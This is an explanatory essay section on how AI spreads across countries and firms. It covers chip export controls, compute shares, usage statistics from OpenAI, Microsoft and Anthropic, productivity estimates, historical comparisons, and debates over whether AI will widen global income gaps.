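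Even so, the controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind. DeepSeek trained the model underlying its R1 reasoning model on 2,048 H800s, chips that the American company Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first rules. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023, but its policy has been inconsistent. In 2025 it stopped sales of another weakened chip, the H20, then allowed them again within months. That December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

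Money is another barrier. Spinning jennies were cheap, but the largest American technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres. AI developers that start late are therefore more like the late industrializers Gerschenkron described, which relied on banks or the state for capital.

In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. These shares are rough, because the data covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. They also count chips by location, and Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries. But a fivefold gap would hold China back even if its developers copied every American idea. It would protect American companies much less from each other, because they can buy the same chips and hire each other's staff. An American lead could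 therefore last much longer than the lead of any one American company.

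## How fast the use of AI is spreading across firms and countries

People and firms can use AI without owning advanced chips, because a phone or browser gives them access to models in foreign data centres. A new model can therefore be in use across much of the world on the day its developer releases it. The adoption lag, which averaged about 40 years for earlier technologies, has almost vanished. How intensively AI is used still differs greatly between countries and firms, and is much harder to measure.

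### How many people use AI

According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Over 100 million people, about one user in twelve, paid for it through personal or business plans. The weekly figure counts all users equally, whether they ask one question a week or work with ChatGPT all day.

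Growth in ChatGPT's weekly users has slowed. According to the OpenAI figures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), the number doubled three times between November 2023 and October 2025, from 100 million to 800 million, but rose by only half over the following year, to 1.2 billion. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that OpenAI had already cited 1.2 billion in late September, so growth may have slowed further since then.

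Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period. It starts from anonymized activity on its own systems, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter figures from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). Microsoft groups mostly richer countries as "North" and mostly poorer ones as "South".

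| Period | World (%) | North (%) | South (%) | Gap (points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening. It is widening in percentage points, but use has grown at nearly the same proportional rate in both. At its recent pace of growth, the South would take four to five years to reach the North's present level.

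Countries that build AI do not necessarily use it most. Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* puts second-quarter AI use at 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 49.6% in France. The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0%. Income does not fully explain the ranking. VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á* reports 27.9% for Vietnam and 13.4% for Thailand, which is richer.

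These estimates are rough. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the figures for many countries in sub-Saharan Africa are just their region's average. Coverage is also weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* adds that Microsoft does not yet count some newer services, and that including them should raise China's share in particular. The world figure of 18.8% is about one billion people, no more than the number of monthly users OpenAI claimed for ChatGPT alone in June. Microsoft must be missing many users, or OpenAI must be counting many people who are outside the age range or have several accounts.

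Anthropic's Economic Index measures the amount of use, though only of its own model, Claude:

usage index = (country's share of all Claude use) / (country's share of the world's working-age population)

A value of 1 means that use is proportional to population. In the June 2026 edition, Australia scored 6.40, Brazil 0.96 and Haiti 0.14, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. *AI Use in Ghana* reports a score of 0.27 for Ghana. India has the second-largest total use but ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026), and about 45% of the tasks Claude is used for there are in software-related occupations. Because Claude is popular with programmers, the index probably exaggerates the gap between countries in overall AI use.

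A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that AI is changing how a country produces things. Tunisia scores 1.40, but THD's *la Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays pour l'utilisation de Claude* reports that 52% of the country's Claude conversations in May were for coursework and 28% were for work. Worldwide, 16% were for coursework and 43% were for work.

### How much firms use it, and whether they produce more

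The US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. Older figures are lower partly because the Bureau previously asked only about AI use in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Estimates of AI use at work depend heavily on whether we count firms or workers. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms had 32% of all employees. The second figure is higher because the firms that use AI are larger on average. Jeffrey Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of people in a survey of individuals used generative AI for work. Figures for firms may miss some of this use, because employees often start using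 a chatbot before their employer adopts one, and the owner may not know.

Firms have become good at predicting their own use of AI. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use it within six months, and just over 21% did, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. Between December and May, 20 to 23% expected to be using it six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). If use keeps rising by six percentage points a year, half of American firms will use AI in about 2031, though this could happen sooner because adoption often speeds up in the middle of an S-shaped curve. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that finance, education and professional services are well ahead of farming, transport and construction.

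None of these figures shows whether firms produce more. A simple calculation shows how widespread use can have a small effect:

gain in output per hour = (share of workers in firms using AI) × (share of their work done with AI) × (gain on that work)

Bonney and colleagues estimate that 32% of workers are in firms that use AI. If those workers used AI for a fifth of their work and did that part 15% better, the overall gain would be about 1%. The fifth is only an illustration, but the 15% is based on a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They found that when a company gave about 5,000 customer-support agents an AI assistant, the agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained most.

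Gains on a task also don't always show up in a firm's accounts. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in jobs well suited to chatbots and linked their answers to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but average effects on earnings and hours were too small to detect, and the data ruled out effects above 1%. Both studies used much weaker tools than those of 2026.

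We would expect large gains to appear first in software. In the first quarter of 2026, programmers uploaded 78% more code changes to GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, than a year earlier. Microsoft also counted 45% more new projects. This is good evidence that programmers are working differently, but weaker evidence that they are producing more useful software, since AI makes it easy to write code that nobody needs.

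### Comparison with electricity, computers and the internet

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history. Microsoft sells AI, but the claim is plausible if speed is measured by how many people use it. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and the personal computer had reached about 20% three years after IBM introduced its first one. At work, AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer. Worldwide, the internet took about ten years from 1995 to reach a billion users.

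The comparison with computers makes AI's spread look faster because early computer buyers had to spend thousands of dollars, while most early users of ChatGPT tried it free on devices they already owned. Counting from ChatGPT's release also makes the spread look faster, because language models had existed for years before then.

Electricity is a better comparison for how much of their work firms do with AI. In 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI, such as the share of all work it does, so we cannot say whether AI is ahead of where electricity was at the same age.

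### What slows use after AI arrives

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people in poor countries still lack the basics needed to use AI. It reports that 66% of people in the Global South have internet access and 48% have basic digital skills, compared with 90% and 70% in the Global North. The number of AI users equals 32% of the number of people with basic digital skills in the South and 39% in the North, so most of the gap in AI use is associated with gaps in skills and access. But Microsoft uses internet access to calculate its estimates of AI use, so part of this association comes from its method.

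Language also affects how fast AI spreads, as it affected the spread of industry when Japan translated technical books. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English on one standard test, while GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points on a harder test. The share of people using AI rose by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. The models' better language skills are a likely cause, though Japan also introduced new policies to promote AI at the same time.

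Firms face different obstacles because they have to put their records in order, decide who checks the AI's work and change jobs around it. Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* reports that 63% of workers in Ireland use AI at work but only 40% say they have had enough training. The law adds delays in fields such as medicine, where a new tool may need approval and someone must be liable for its mistakes. Heavier use also needs more data centres and power stations. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centres would use more than twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024.

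### Will it take decades?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these obstacles will spread AI's economic effects over decades. Researchers can invent new methods and individuals can try new products quickly, but an economy changes only as fast as its organizations and laws do. For example, factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years.

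Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in a hospital. They also note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Their opponents reply that an AI system might do much of the adapting itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AI that would work like a remote employee. A firm could give it an account and a list of tasks without having to rebuild much of the firm's software first. He expected such AI to arrive before firms had finished adapting to earlier models, so its economic effects would be sudden.

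OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are a step in this direction. Mediasat reports that each has its own computer in the cloud, browses websites made for people and, with permission, signs in to the user's accounts. Yet the user must confirm every payment, the payment service works only in the United States, and the agents reached most plans in Europe months after their launch. These limits have to do with trust and probably law, so better AI alone does not remove them.

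The reply is strong for work that people already do remotely on a computer, because firms have already reorganized that work so that a stranger can do it. It is much weaker for farms, building sites and hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical cases can't show whether the reply is right, because none of those technologies could help to install itself. It would be better to track the share of working hours in which people use AI and the share of tasks it completes without them. If both rose quickly in ordinary firms, a forecast that AI will take decades to spread would look too slow.

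### A second Great Divergence?

In January 2026 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* whether AI could open a new income gap like the one that followed the Industrial Revolution. The paper gives no firm answer. It compares countries on investment, performance and adoption, and notes that many of these measures double every few months.

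The paper also has an open political aim. It praises the Trump administration for laying the groundwork for American "dominance" and ends with the president's policies for staying ahead. By that standard, a divergence led by the United States would be a success. We should therefore treat the paper as a source of a useful question and a set of indicators, but be cautious about which indicators it emphasizes. The United States leads in investment, but its 21st place in Microsoft's ranking suggests that it could develop the best models and still be slower than other countries to use them.

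The UN Development Programme treats the same possibility as a danger. Its report *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), on Asia and the Pacific, argues that AI could reverse a long period in which poorer countries were catching up with richer ones. Countries with reliable power, skilled workers and capable governments would benefit first, while others could lose jobs to automation before they benefited much from AI. The report also estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to the region's yearly growth, so the danger it describes is that countries would share a large gain unequally. The catching up was already slow, and had stopped in almost half of developing economies by 2026.

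Latham-Proença's essay for Coefficient Giving estimates the cost of a ten-year lag in a much more extreme case. His central scenario assumes 18% annual growth, with machines taking over nearly all work, including physical work. Those lagging are the low- and middle-income countries outside China, which have 5.4 billion people and an average income of $4,200. After 25 years, their income would be about four-fifths lower than without the lag, though still far higher than today. Each year cut from the lag would be worth $42.6 trillion at a 4% discount rate, nearly twice what these countries now earn in a year.

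The essay gives other reasons besides low wages to expect a delay. More of a rich country's output comes from office work, which AI can do first. Robots are expensive, and investment booms in rich countries could raise interest rates elsewhere. Poor countries also have fewer factories and power lines to support new machines. The ten-year figure is a guess informed by history. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

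The result depends most on whether full automation happens. Most economists expect AI to add tenths of a percentage point to growth, and the essay cites an International Monetary Fund scenario in which high adoption raises sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over ten years. Latham-Proença concedes that if robots cannot do most physical work, poor countries could specialize in it, and his main argument would matter much less. We cannot tell from today's adoption figures which case is more likely. In Microsoft's data, the South lags by four to five years in using chatbots, which people can use free on a phone, and robots would probably take longer to spread.
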